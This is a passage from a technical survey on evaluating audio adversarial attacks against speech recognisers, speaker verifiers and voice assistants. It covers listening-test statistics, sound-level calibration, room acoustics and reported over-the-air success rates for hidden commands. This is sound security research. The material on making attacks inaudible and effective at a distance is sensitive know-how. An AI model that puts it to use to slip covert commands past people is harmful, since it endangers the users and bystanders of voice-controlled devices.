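Most people who encounter an attack have no original to compare it with, so Vadillo and Santana asked listeners to rate single clips from 1 (clearly perturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly free of artificial perturbation). A rating of 4 allowed for noise that probably came from a poor microphone or the surroundings.

The results depended on how loud the recording was. Among quiet recordings, listeners gave 86.9% of attacked clips one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. Among loud recordings, attacked clips received one of the two highest ratings more often than clean clips did. The clean clips are a necessary baseline because listeners are suspicious of some ordinary recordings too.

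The wording of the question also matters. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers to decide whether a clip was clean or contained unusual noise, artefacts or manipulations. That question tells people what to listen for, so they will probably notice more than someone who hears the clip by chance. The online player also displayed a small picture of each waveform, so in the questions that presented an original and an attack together, participants might have seen a difference they couldn't hear.

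### Transcribing speech and hidden commands

Transcription can test whether listeners still understand the original words or can make out a hidden command, but not whether they hear anything odd. In a test by Du and colleagues, people recognised 93.5% of clean commands and 92.0% of attacked ones, and nobody heard the command the attacker intended. But 38.5% of participants called the attacked clips a little noisy and another 10.5% called them noisy. These figures support the claim that the attack left the original command intelligible, which is narrower than Du and colleagues' conclusion that the attack was stealthy.

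The order of questions matters in listening tests for hidden commands, because people hear words more easily once they know what to expect. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played each of six attacked clips three times to 25 people. After the first hearing, they asked whether anything was abnormal. After the second, they revealed that the clip contained a voice and asked for any words. After the third, they offered eight phrases to choose from.

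For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the words were hard to make out. Yakura and Sakuma went further and called the attacks almost unnoticeable, although they also said the clips sounded like noise. According to Vadillo and Santana, a considerable share of listeners in this study and a similar one reported abnormal noise.

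A failed transcription doesn't prove that people understood nothing. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, studied garbled commands made with a 2016 method whose inventors had reported that people could not understand them. Lepori and Firestone confirmed that listeners could hardly transcribe such clips, but other groups did much better at easier tasks:

| Task | Correct | Guessing |
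|---|---|---|
| Transcribe a clip after one hearing | 0.6% | Near 0% |
| Choose between a clip and the same clip played backwards | 70.6% | 50% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% | 50% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 50% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 50% |

The answer choices may have helped listeners work out what they had heard. In another experiment, the choices appeared only after the clip ended, and listeners who played it just once still chose the right word 69.8% of the time.

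A person at home would not get two answers to choose from, so these scores overstate how well someone would understand an unexpected command. But understanding part of a command can be enough to alert the listener, as in Lepori and Firestone's example of a phone user who makes out only "9-1-1". The exact percentages apply to one old kind of attack, but the gap between transcription and easier tasks is a reason to use both kinds of task.

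### Vadillo and Santana's experiment

Vadillo and Santana (January 2020, revised February 2021) tested whether keeping a perturbation within the usual limit, a peak difference below −32 dB, stops listeners from noticing it. For clips with speech, their perturbations averaged between −48.1 dB (for "left") and −40.2 dB (for "up"). The average exceeded the limit only for clips with no speech, at −29.5 dB.

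They sorted recordings into quiet, medium and loud by the average size of the samples in the file, not by the level at the listener's ear. Each of the 18 participants heard recordings from only one group and completed six ABX trials, giving 36 trials per group:

| Recordings | Correct answers | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
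| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

The listeners' confidence followed the same pattern. They reported high confidence in more than three-quarters of their answers for quiet and medium recordings, but low confidence in three-quarters of their answers for loud ones.

The −32 dB limit therefore failed by a wide margin for two of the three groups. A later version of the study, with 36 people, also found the usual measures unreliable, according to the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) press release *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021).

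Vadillo and Santana's remedy is to measure the spoken part and the background separately. The spoken part runs from sample a to sample b and holds about 95% of the energy:

Σₐᵇ xᵢ² / Σ xᵢ² ≈ 0.95.

In each part they compare the perturbation with the clean audio, using both the largest sample and the average absolute sample:

mean level = 20 log₁₀((1/n) Σ |xᵢ|),

where n is the number of samples in that part. The perturbation's level minus the clean audio's gives the difference.

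The two parts can give very different results. In one of Vadillo and Santana's published sound examples, the conventional difference was −40 dB but the background difference was −19 dB. In another, the conventional difference was −50 dB and the background difference was −32 dB. A limit on the whole clip would have to be much stricter to give the background the same protection.

The split suits a one-word command, but in a longer sentence the part counted as speech also contains pauses. Measuring each pause separately would extend the method to longer recordings. The method also needs more testing against listeners' judgements. Vadillo and Santana consider the background figure closer to human judgement, but their ABX test grouped recordings by loudness rather than by that figure.

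### What 20 correct answers out of 36 can establish

Listeners who only guessed would get at least 20 of 36 trials right about 31% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is far above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. However, the confidence interval for the share of correct answers reaches 72%, so the data don't establish Vadillo and Santana's conclusion that listeners could not distinguish the loud recordings from the attacks.

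To see what 72% would mean, suppose that a listener hears the difference in a share q of trials and guesses in the rest. The success rate is then

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

A rate of 72% means that people hear the difference in 44% of trials, which the result for loud recordings does not rule out.

The test was also too small to detect a modest ability reliably. With 36 trials, a result needs at least 24 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the true success rate were 60%, listeners would reach 24 only about 26% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The approximate number of independent trials this requires is

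n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²,

where p is the true success rate. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% limit and 80% power.

| True success rate | Share of trials in which people hear the difference | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | About 37 |
| 60% | 20% | About 150 |
| 55% | 10% | About 620 |

Hi-fi enthusiasts have had the same argument about amplifiers. A letter in Stereophile, an audio magazine, objected that small listening tests are unlikely to find real differences. It recommended choosing acceptable risks of missing a real difference and of finding one that isn't there, using those risks to set the number of trials, and reporting them to readers.

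### Repeated listeners and clips

These calculations assume independent trials. Six answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of six people, because someone with sharp hearing or good headphones will tend to do well every time. If each listener completes m trials and the correlation between a listener's answers is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

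If each person completes six trials and responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, an illustrative value, 36 trials provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. At the same correlation, researchers would need about 315 trials to match 150 independent ones if each person completed 12, which would take about 26 people.

Treating each listener's trials as independent can change a test's conclusion. Suppose 20 people complete ten trials each and are right 58% of the time. If all 200 trials were independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound would be about 52%, which is above the 50% expected from guessing. If trials by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 trials provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the bound falls to about 48%.

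Clips have the same problem. Testing a thousand people on three recordings would give a precise result for those three but little information about others. In the ABX test by Schwarzer and colleagues, results varied between clips as well as between people. Researchers can account for repeated answers from the same listener and about the same clip with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that estimates how much success varies between listeners and between clips.

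An average can also hide one very good listener. If nine people guess and a tenth is right 95% of the time, the group's expected score is 54.5%. In a large group somebody will also do well by luck, so finding such a listener takes more than picking the best scorer. A fresh set of trials for the top scorers would show whether their results were luck.

### Checks on attention and sensitivity

Online tests need a way to detect people who aren't listening. Lepori and Firestone began with a sound check, in which participants had to recognise a Bach cello suite as music. Some later trials contained a plain tone or clear speech with an obvious correct response. On average, 77% of participants met all the requirements. Lepori and Firestone had set the rules in advance, and their findings remained significant when they included everyone.

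Passing such checks shows that a person is paying attention and has working sound, but not that they could hear a faint hiss. To test for that ability, the ITU recommends adding faults that experts are known to hear but untrained people miss. If every listener identifies these, a failure to hear the fault under study is much more convincing. An attack study could use a slightly stronger version of the same perturbation as the added fault.

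Removing participants can bias the result, so the ITU asks researchers to report their criteria for doing so. It says researchers are never justified in excluding people because they disagree with the average. In an audibility test, a participant who disagrees may be the only one who hears the attack.

The recordings must also give listeners a fair chance of hearing the perturbation. The ITU requires material that reveals faults, which for steady noise means quiet recordings with pauses. If Vadillo and Santana had used only loud recordings, they would have found no significant evidence that people could hear their perturbations.

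### Testing for near-inaudibility

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that listeners are guessing, so a small or careless experiment makes an attack look inaudible. An equivalence test instead requires researchers to show that the attack is hard to hear. They choose in advance a success rate that would be too high, such as 60%, and call the attack nearly inaudible only if the data rule out that rate and anything above it.

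With 36 independent trials, passing would take 16 or fewer correct answers, which is below the 18 expected from guessing. Vadillo and Santana's result of 20 correct answers would not pass. If people were only guessing, about 150 trials would give a roughly 80% chance of passing.

The 60% limit is a judgement about how much detection is acceptable. A reply in an audio forum thread, *Questions about pd*, gives the example of a drinks company that might change a recipe if no more than 15% of people can taste the difference. The equivalent success rate in an ABX test is 57.5%. An attacker who needs to fool one person once might accept more detection than someone who plans to play the sound to thousands.

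### Can anyone verify that an attack is imperceptible?

Some researchers doubt that listening tests can establish imperceptibility at all, because hearing, training, headphones, volume and background noise vary, and no experiment can cover every combination. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) raises this objection to studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It argues that definitions of imperceptibility are too coarse, and that researchers can't control these workers' equipment or how sensitive their hearing is. It therefore says claims of imperceptibility should come from strict tests in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. The paper's own online study tested whether the attacked audio sounded plausible, which is a weaker requirement.

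The objection is right about claims without stated limits. Even under the ITU's strict procedure, a result is in principle valid only for the expert listeners who took part. But researchers can test a claim with stated limits, for example that trained listeners answer correctly in less than 60% of ABX trials with a given set of recordings, on specified headphones and at a measured volume. Another laboratory could repeat the test and prove the claim wrong.

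The ITU's standard specifies many of the test conditions, including a reference listening level of 78 dB, weighted to reflect the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies, and a strict limit on background noise. It recommends sessions of no more than 20 to 30 minutes, with rests at least as long. Twenty listeners are often enough when conditions are tightly controlled, though showing that an attack is nearly inaudible may require more.

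An online study can refute a claim of imperceptibility more easily than it can support one, because researchers have little control over listeners' equipment and surroundings. If people with cheap headphones in noisy rooms can reliably identify an attack, it is audible in at least those conditions, but if they fail, the equipment or the noise may be the reason.

An attack is usually easier to notice in a laboratory test, where trained listeners can compare it with the original, than in everyday listening. However, someone at home may play the recording louder than the laboratory did and hear noise in the pauses. Repeating the test at the highest volume people are likely to use would cover that case.

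## Sound pressure, distance and rooms

How loudly an attack plays depends on the equipment and the room as well as the file, so researchers have to measure it in the air.

### From a file to a microphone

A converter turns the file's samples into a voltage, and an amplifier multiplies it by a gain that depends on the volume setting. The loudspeaker's response, the distance, reflections and room noise affect what reaches the microphone. Many devices then apply noise reduction and automatic gain control, which turns quiet passages up and loud ones down.

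Playback can change the SNR even when one loudspeaker plays the whole of x + δ. For example, a small loudspeaker may reproduce almost nothing below 200 Hz. If half of the speech power but hardly any of the perturbation power is in that range, the SNR falls by about 3 dB.

Automatic gain control multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at any moment, so it doesn't change their ratio at that moment, but it can change their ratio over a whole recording. For example, if the gain rises by 12 dB whenever the talker pauses, a steady hiss is recorded at four times the amplitude in the pauses as during speech. Android's audio documentation gives examples in which phones tune this control for a nearby talker in voice calls and for a distant one in video recording. A phone that hasn't moved can therefore record the same sound at different levels in these two uses.

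More sound at the microphone does not always help the attacker, because microphones can overload. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019), a microphone very close to the loudspeaker clipped the signal, which cut off part of the perturbation and made the attack less reliable.

Torp and colleagues described their equipment and its placement in enough detail for others to copy. They played their attacks through one studio loudspeaker in a parked SUV, with the engine off and the windows closed, and placed the microphone 18 inches in front of the loudspeaker. When they recorded on an iPhone 16 Pro, they disabled all configurable audio processing. Reproducing the strength of an attack also requires a measured sound level, because the same setup can be used at any volume.

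### Calibration

The speech in the earlier ten-second example has an RMS of 0.1, which is 20 dB below full scale. If a sound level meter at the listener's seat reads 60 dB SPL during the speech, the level in the air is 80 dB higher than the level in the file. The hiss, at 60 dB below full scale, should therefore reach the same seat at about 20 dB SPL. This estimate is approximate because the loudspeaker may reproduce the frequencies in the hiss and the speech differently, and it holds only while the volume and the listener's position stay the same.

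Microphones need calibrating too. *Noise Exposure and Control*, a textbook chapter by Grinshpun, Kim and Murphy, describes a calibrator that fits over the microphone and produces a tone of known level, typically 94 dB at 1,000 Hz. The tone and the attack must be recorded at the same gain. If the tone then has an RMS of 0.05 and the attack has an RMS of 0.001, the attack is 34 dB weaker, so it reached the microphone at 60 dB SPL.

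Some phones come with an approximate calibration. Android's compatibility rules recommend that, in recordings for speech recognition, a 1,000 Hz tone at 90 dB SPL beside the microphone should have an RMS of 2,500 on the 16-bit scale. Anything from 1,770 to 3,530 is acceptable, so two phones that follow the recommendation can differ by 6 dB. A phone exactly on target would record the same tone at 60 dB SPL with an RMS of about 79. The rules also require phones to turn off automatic gain control and noise reduction by default in these recordings. Android's documentation sets no explicit gain requirement for other kinds of recording, so nobody can look up the conversion for just any phone clip. Even Android's *Audio frequency tests* call for a sound level meter as well as a reference microphone.

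Weak perturbations are hard to measure directly because of background noise. Even the echo-free chamber that Szurley and Kolter used had a background level of 36 dBA (a decibel scale adjusted for human hearing), which is too loud for measuring a 20 dB hiss. Researchers can subtract the background's power from the total, but small errors in the total then cause large errors in the result. With a 40 dB background, a total of 40.4 dB implies a perturbation of 29.8 dB, while 40.2 dB implies 26.7 dB. It is easier to play the perturbation alone with 40 dB of extra gain and subtract 40 dB from the measurement, so that a reading of 60 dB gives a level of 20 dB. This works if the equipment responds in proportion and doesn't adjust its own volume.

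### Pressure, exposure and power

Sound pressure is the difference between the momentary pressure of the air and its resting pressure. ISO (2007), the international standards body, defines sound pressure level in a form equivalent to

L_p = 20 log₁₀(p/p₀), with p₀ = 20 micropascals,

where p is normally the RMS pressure. A pressure of 0.02 pascals gives 60 dB, and 1 pascal gives 94 dB.

A-weighting adjusts the level at each frequency before the meter adds them up, roughly following the ear's sensitivity to quiet sounds. In Grinshpun and colleagues' table, the adjustment is −16.1 dB at 125 Hz, −3.2 dB at 500 Hz, zero at 1,000 Hz and +1.2 dB at 2,000 Hz. A 125 Hz hum at 60 dB SPL measures about 44 dBA, and a 2,000 Hz whistle at the same pressure measures about 61 dBA. The weighting gives a rough idea of how loud a sound seems by itself, but it doesn't account for masking, so two attacks at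 35 dBA may differ greatly in how easily people notice them.

Meters also smooth the pressure over time, with a "fast" or a "slow" setting. If a report doesn't name the weighting or the time setting, readers should assume A-weighting and the fast setting, according to the entry *weighted sound pressure level* in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of electrical engineering. Stating both is safer, since papers on attacks often use "dB" for several things.

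The equivalent continuous level averages the squared pressure over a stated time T:

L_eq = 10 log₁₀((1/T) ∫ p² dt / p₀²).

For short sounds, the result depends on the choice of T, just as the SNR depends on the length of the file. A burst at 60 dB that lasts 0.64 seconds has an equivalent level of 48 dB over ten seconds and 40 dB over a minute. Sound exposure avoids this problem by adding up the squared pressure without averaging it. The sound exposure level compares that sum with the reference pressure squared, lasting one second, as in Electropedia's *sound exposure level* (1994). For a measurement lasting T seconds,

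L_E = L_eq + 10 log₁₀(T/1 second).

The burst has a sound exposure level of 58 dB over either period if the rest of the period is silent. Steady speech at 60 dB for ten seconds has a sound exposure level of 70 dB.

These quantities all describe the sound at one point, whereas sound power describes the source. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technology for a Quieter America* (2010) defines it as the sound energy that a source radiates per unit of time, in watts. Its level in decibels is relative to one picowatt, a trillionth of a watt. Multiplying a steady power by its duration gives the energy in joules. A level of 70 dB could therefore be a pressure, exposure or power level, and the three are not interchangeable.

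| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether a person can hear the attack | SPL at the ear, by frequency and moment, for the attack and for the sounds that might mask it |
| Roughly how loud it seems by itself | A-weighted level at the ear |
| How much sound the source puts out | Sound power, or total energy for a sound of limited length |
| How strong the attack is at the microphone | SPL there without A-weighting, together with the level of the speech |

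A-weighting is a poor way to measure the sound level at a microphone because it reflects the ear's lower sensitivity to low frequencies, which a machine may not share. Android's rules recommend a microphone response that is flat to within 3 dB between 100 and 4,000 Hz. On a phone that follows this recommendation, a 125 Hz component would reach the speech recogniser at nearly full strength, even though A-weighting reduces it by 16 dB.

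Unweighted readings also cover a limited frequency range. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the standard unweighted setting as flat from 10 to 20,000 Hz. An attack at 25,000 Hz is outside that range, so measuring it takes a microphone and meter built for ultrasound.

### Output and distance in a free field

A free field is a space without reflections, such as open air or an echo-free chamber. If a small source radiates equally in all directions, its power spreads over a sphere that grows with distance. Suppose the level 1 metre away is 60 dB SPL.

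1. At 60 dB SPL, about a millionth of a watt passes through each square metre.
2. A sphere with a radius of 1 metre has an area of 4π, or 12.6 square metres.
3. The source therefore radiates about 12.6 millionths of a watt, or roughly 13 microwatts.
4. Over ten seconds, it radiates about 0.13 millijoules.

In decibels, with the distance r in metres, Grinshpun and colleagues' rule is

L_W = L_p + 20 log₁₀ r + 11,

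where L_W is the sound power level. It gives 71 dB relative to a picowatt, the same 13 microwatts.

Energy is useful for comparing the total output of sounds, but it doesn't show whether anyone would hear them, because sounds with the same energy can differ greatly in loudness. If the source released its 0.13 millijoules in a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds, its power would be a hundred times greater and the level at 1 metre would be 80 dB.

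Doubling the distance makes the sphere four times larger, so the level falls by 6 dB:

L_p(r₂) = L_p(r₁) − 20 log₁₀(r₂/r₁).

| Distance from the source | Level |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 66 dB |
| 1 m | 60 dB |
| 2 m | 54 dB |
| 4 m | 48 dB |
| 8 m | 42 dB |

The power is 13 microwatts in every row. A paper that reports "60 dB" without a distance could be describing any of a wide range of sources.

According to ISVR's *Point Sources*, a tutorial from the University of Southampton, the point-source model is a good approximation for a sealed-box loudspeaker at low frequencies. At high frequencies, loudspeakers send more of their sound forwards, so a reading taken in front overstates the total output. Nearby surfaces also affect the reading. A source on the floor in a corner radiates into an eighth of a sphere, and Grinshpun and colleagues' formula then gives a level 9 dB higher for the same power.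 A reading of 60 dB at 1 metre from such a source therefore corresponds to about 1.6 microwatts of sound power, compared with 13 microwatts for a source radiating equally in all directions.

Measurements very close to a loudspeaker are also hard to convert to other distances. OSHA warns that small changes in position can greatly change the reading in the near field, which some definitions extend to one wavelength of the lowest frequency present. At 250 Hz, a wavelength is about 1.4 metres. A reading at 0.3 metres, the distance used in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, may be accurate for that microphone's position but a poor basis for calculating the level across a room.

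### A talker and an attack loudspeaker

Consider a person whose speech is 60 dB SPL at 1 metre and a loudspeaker of equal output that plays only the perturbation. The talker is 0.5 metres from a smart speaker's microphone, and the loudspeaker is 4 metres from it. A bystander sits 1 metre from the loudspeaker and 3 metres from the talker. In a free field, the levels are:

| Place | Speech | Perturbation | SNR |
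|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 66 dB | 48 dB | 18 dB |
| Bystander | 50.5 dB | 60 dB | −9.5 dB |

The speech has more than 60 times the power of the perturbation at the microphone, but one-ninth of its power at the bystander's position. The two SNRs differ by 27.5 dB, although neither source has changed. One SNR therefore can't describe both how strong the attack is at the microphone and how prominent it is to the bystander.

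Turning the loudspeaker up by 18 dB would make the perturbation as strong as the speech at the microphone. It would also raise the loudspeaker's output to about 0.8 milliwatts and bring the perturbation to 78 dB where the bystander sits. Reporting only the 0 dB SNR at the microphone would leave out the very loud noise that the bystander would hear.

An experiment's layout can remove most of this difference. Szurley and Kolter also played the speech and the perturbation through separate loudspeakers, but only 4 inches apart, with the microphone 6 inches away. From across a room, the distances to the two loudspeakers would be almost equal, so the ratio would vary much less from seat to seat than in the example. They measured an average of 66.7 dBA at the microphone for the two signals combined, so the perturbation's own strength can't be determined from that figure.

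*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) varied the angle instead, playing a mixture of ordinary speech and the attack at 15-degree steps around the device, at a constant distance of 0.5 metres. If both parts of a mixture come from one loudspeaker, moving it changes them together. Such a test shows how direction affects the attack, but not how the ratio between the speech and the attack changes when the user and the attacker are in different parts of the room.

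### Reflections and background noise

Indoors, sound also reaches the listener by way of the walls, floor and ceiling. The level therefore falls by less than 6 dB per doubling of distance, and OSHA notes that reflected sound dominates far from the source unless the surfaces are very absorbent. A standard approximation adds the two contributions:

L_p = L_W + 10 log₁₀(1/(4πr²) + 4/A).

The first term in the brackets is the direct sound, and the second is the reflected sound, which the formula treats as equally strong everywhere. A is the room's absorption, expressed as an equivalent area of perfectly absorbing surface.

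Take a room of 50 cubic metres in which sound needs half a second to fade by 60 dB, so that A is about 16 square metres. If the talker and the loudspeaker keep the same power as before, the levels become:

| Place | Speech | Perturbation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 68.5 dB | 65 dB | 3.5 dB |
| Bystander | 65 dB | 66 dB | −1 dB |

The reflections bring the two SNRs much closer together because they raise the distant loudspeaker's level at the microphone by 17 dB and the nearby talker's by only 2.5 dB. Real rooms fall between this idealised case and a free field, so the free-field SNR of 18 dB could be badly wrong in a kitchen.

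A higher level at the microphone doesn't guarantee a stronger effect on the model. Much of the perturbation now arrives as overlapping echoes, which may damage the pattern the attack relies on. An SNR of 3.5 dB in this room is not equivalent to a file mixed at 3.5 dB.

Background noise is a third sound at both places. In the free-field example, noise of 40 dB would be only 8 dB weaker than the perturbation at the microphone. Counting it as part of the perturbation would lower the SNR only from 18 to 17.4 dB, which could hide a serious problem for the attacker, because the noise may drown out the weaker parts of the perturbation. Papers should therefore give the noise level separately, ideally by frequency. Noise can also help the attacker by masking the perturbation for people, but only while its source, such as a ventilation fan, is running.

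### Room impulse responses

A room impulse response is the sound that arrives at one position in a room after a source at another position emits an extremely short click. It begins with the direct sound, followed by separate early echoes and then a dense, fading tail. A response measured with a real loudspeaker and microphone also includes their effects.

Every sample of an audio file acts like a small click. To predict the sound at the microphone, a program makes a copy of the impulse response for each sample, scales it by the sample's value, delays it to the sample's position and adds up all the copies. This is convolution:

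(h ∗ x)ₙ = Σₖ hₖ xₙ₋ₖ,

where h is the impulse response. As a tiny example, let h be 1, 0, 0.5, which means the direct sound followed by one echo of half the amplitude two samples later. If the file contains the samples 1 and 2, the result is 1, 2, 0.5, 1.

For the talker and the attack loudspeaker, the signal at the microphone is

y = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ + n,

where h₁ is the path from the talker, h₂ is the path from the loudspeaker and n is the background noise. The SNR there compares the power of h₁ ∗ x with that of h₂ ∗ δ. The bystander needs two other impulse responses, because both paths end somewhere else. If one loudspeaker plays x + δ, then h₁ and h₂ are the same.

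For a recording made in a room, the clean speech x is a better reference after it has travelled the same path as the attack audio. Subtracting the original file instead would count every echo of the clean speech as part of the perturbation.

Researchers can measure impulse responses or simulate them. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) first simulated the loudspeaker's frequency response, then convolved the result with simulated responses for more than 700 rooms, with the walls, loudspeaker and microphone in different positions. Covering many rooms matters because an impulse response describes only one pair of loudspeaker and microphone positions, and it changes when someone opens a door or moves a chair.

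Convolution also assumes that doubling the input doubles the output. It therefore leaves out clipping, loudspeaker distortion and automatic gain control, which need separate models or a real recording.

### Masking where the listener sits

A masking threshold computed from the file may not apply in a room, because the path to the listener changes both the clean audio and the perturbation.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* convolves the attacked audio and some added noise with a room impulse response before passing them to the recogniser, but it computes the masking penalty from the perturbation before the room changes it. A low penalty is therefore evidence about how audible the attack is in the file itself, and doesn't establish that people in the room would fail to hear it.

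In the earlier masking example, a 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz gave a threshold of 32 dB near 1,170 Hz, and the perturbation there was at 20 dB. If the masker comes from the talker and the perturbation from the loudspeaker, with both levels measured at 1 metre in a free field, the perturbation would be 12 dB below the threshold for a person 1 metre from each. For the bystander, who is 3 metres from the talker but 1 metre from the loudspeaker, the masker falls to 50.5 dB and the threshold to about 19 dB. The perturbation stays at 20 dB, which is slightly above the threshold.

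Timing can reduce the masking further. If the speech and the perturbation line up at the microphone, the perturbation reaches the bystander about 16 milliseconds before the speech meant to hide it, because the path differences add up to 5.5 metres. A loud sound does little to hide a weaker one that comes before it, so the perturbation may be audible at the start of a word even if it is below the threshold later in the word.

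Reverberation partly helps the attacker, because the fading speech can mask the perturbation in short gaps. In the room described above, speech fades by 24 dB in the first 0.2 seconds after it stops. Speech at 60 dB would then have fallen to 36 dB, still well above a steady hiss at 20 dB. After a third of a second the two levels would be equal, and in a longer pause the hiss would be exposed unless background noise covered it. A threshold computed from the file would not account for this masking or for the perturbation's own echoes, which can spill into gaps that the attacker left silent.

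A calculation for a real room therefore has to convolve the speech and the perturbation with the impulse responses of their own paths to the listener, set both to measured sound levels, and include background noise among the sounds that can mask the attack. Repeating the calculation for several seats would show where the perturbation stays below the threshold. Simulations that already vary the microphone's position could vary the listener's in the same way.

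## What over-the-air experiments have measured

Experiments with real loudspeakers differ in their targets, rooms, volumes and definitions of success. In many, the attacker tries to make a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase, so a low word error rate against that phrase is better for the attacker. In others, the attacker only tries to make the transcript wrong, so a high word error rate against the words actually spoken is better.

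Newer systems have replaced the recognisers attacked in four of the experiments. Three of the four attacked DeepSpeech. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) tested music clips at close range, Szurley and Kolter (2019) tested in an echo-free chamber, and *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) tested distances of up to 8 metres in an office. The fourth, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023), compared four attacks on a different recogniser.

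Wang, Lei and colleagues replayed attacks on speaker verification for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (September 2025). In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that regenerates the speech instead of adding a perturbation to it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026) covers AI assistants that pick up an attacker's command while the user is talking.

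| Experiment | Room and noise | Distance | Playback level | Success over the air | Evidence on audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2018 | Meeting room | About 0.5 m | Not stated | 50% to 100% | SNR; 25 listeners per clip |
| Szurley and Kolter, 2019 | Echo-free chamber, 36 dBA | 0.15 m with two loudspeakers; varied with one | 66.7 dBA at the microphone with two loudspeakers | 3 of 4 plays with two loudspeakers | SNR and PESQ |
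| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Office, 35 to 50 dB SPL | 0.5 to 8 m | 45 to 75 dB SPL | 90% at 6 m, or at 3 m with better sound | Mel-cepstral distance; 50 listeners |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023 | Small, fairly quiet office | 0.5, 2 and 3 m | Not stated | 0%, or 8.4% after tuning to the room | SNR; 25 listeners |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Soundproof studio | 0.3 m | Not stated | 33.5% or 100%, depending on the target | Limit on the maximum norm |
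| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Indoors | One layout, phone facing the loudspeaker | One fixed volume | Word error rate of 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean audio | Quality scores; 10 listeners |
| *Piggybacking on Perception*, 2026 | Several, indoors and outdoors | 0.5 m for angles; up to 5 m | "Within safe limits" | 69% head-on, 28% from the side | 20 people using the phone under attack |

### Loudspeakers and microphones

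Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases, such as "open the door", in four-second clips of a pop song and a Bach cello suite. They put a small JBL loudspeaker about 0.5 metres from a Sony microphone and played each clip ten times. For each of the six combinations of song and phrase, they found a version that worked all ten times, at SNRs from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. When they accepted success in at least half of the plays, the perturbation could be 0.4 to 6.1 dB weaker. "OK Google" in the pop song worked every time at 2.6 dB and nine times out of ten at 8.7 dB. According to the paper's tables, the pop song needed a weaker perturbation than the cello suite for all three phrases, although the paper's text states the reverse.

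These SNRs were calculated from the audio files, before playback. Much of a cello's power is below the perturbation's range of 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, and small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, so playing the Bach clips through one may well have reduced their SNR.

Szurley and Kolter measured the sound in the air using a Polk loudspeaker, a measurement microphone and a sound level meter. They gradually moved the microphone away from the loudspeaker. Because the chamber had no echoes, this mainly lowered the level. The attack did better once the microphone was far enough away to stop clipping. The results between 60 and 70 dBA are hard to interpret, because the paper defines word error rate as a proportion but gives averages of 3.0 and 4.0, which may be numbers of wrong words.

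Their result was clearer when they played the speech and the perturbation through separate loudspeakers. DeepSpeech produced exactly the target phrase in three of four plays when a language model corrected its output. With only four plays, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 19% to 99%.

The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues used far more recordings and tested nine pairs of loudspeaker and phone, always at an angle of 90 degrees. One attack, made with full knowledge of a speaker verifier called RawNet, succeeded 100% of the time as a file and 33.5% of the time on average after replay. The replay success rate varied with the equipment, from an average of 21.6% for one pair to 48.3% for another. More expensive loudspeakers did not reliably raise it. The average was 31.4% for the $50 loudspeaker, 38.6% for the $90 one and 30.6% for the $300 one.

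The same kind of attack on another verifier, ECAPA, succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with every pair of devices. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two systems process sound. RawNet learns its features directly from the waveform, while ECAPA starts from features that are modeled on human hearing and are less sensitive to the distortion. The loss from replay therefore depends on the verifier, so one cannot subtract a fixed amount for a given room or loudspeaker from every result on files.

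When the researchers allowed for replay while making the attack, its average success rate against RawNet rose to 66.9%. The rate ranged from 40.4% to 83.8% across pairs of loudspeakers and phones, so a study using only one pair could have reported either figure for the same method. Chen and colleagues found a similar spread between phones in 2020. At 3 metres, one version of their attack succeeded almost every time on an iPhone 8 and a Samsung Galaxy S7, but only about half the time on a cheaper Nexus 5X.

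### Distance and direction

Chen and colleagues made one version of their attack for reliability and another for better sound. They played both versions through a bookshelf loudspeaker, repeating each clip 100 times at each position. With a clear path to the phone, the reliable version always produced the whole target phrase at up to 5 metres, but its success rate fell to 90% at 6 metres and 50% at 8 metres. The better-sounding version succeeded more than 90% of the time at up to 3 metres, but 50% of the time at 5 metres and 5% at 8 metres.

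They also put the loudspeaker behind walls and wooden partitions. The reliable version then succeeded more than 85% of the time at 11 of 20 positions. The better-sounding version did much worse, and they advised using it only when the path was clear.

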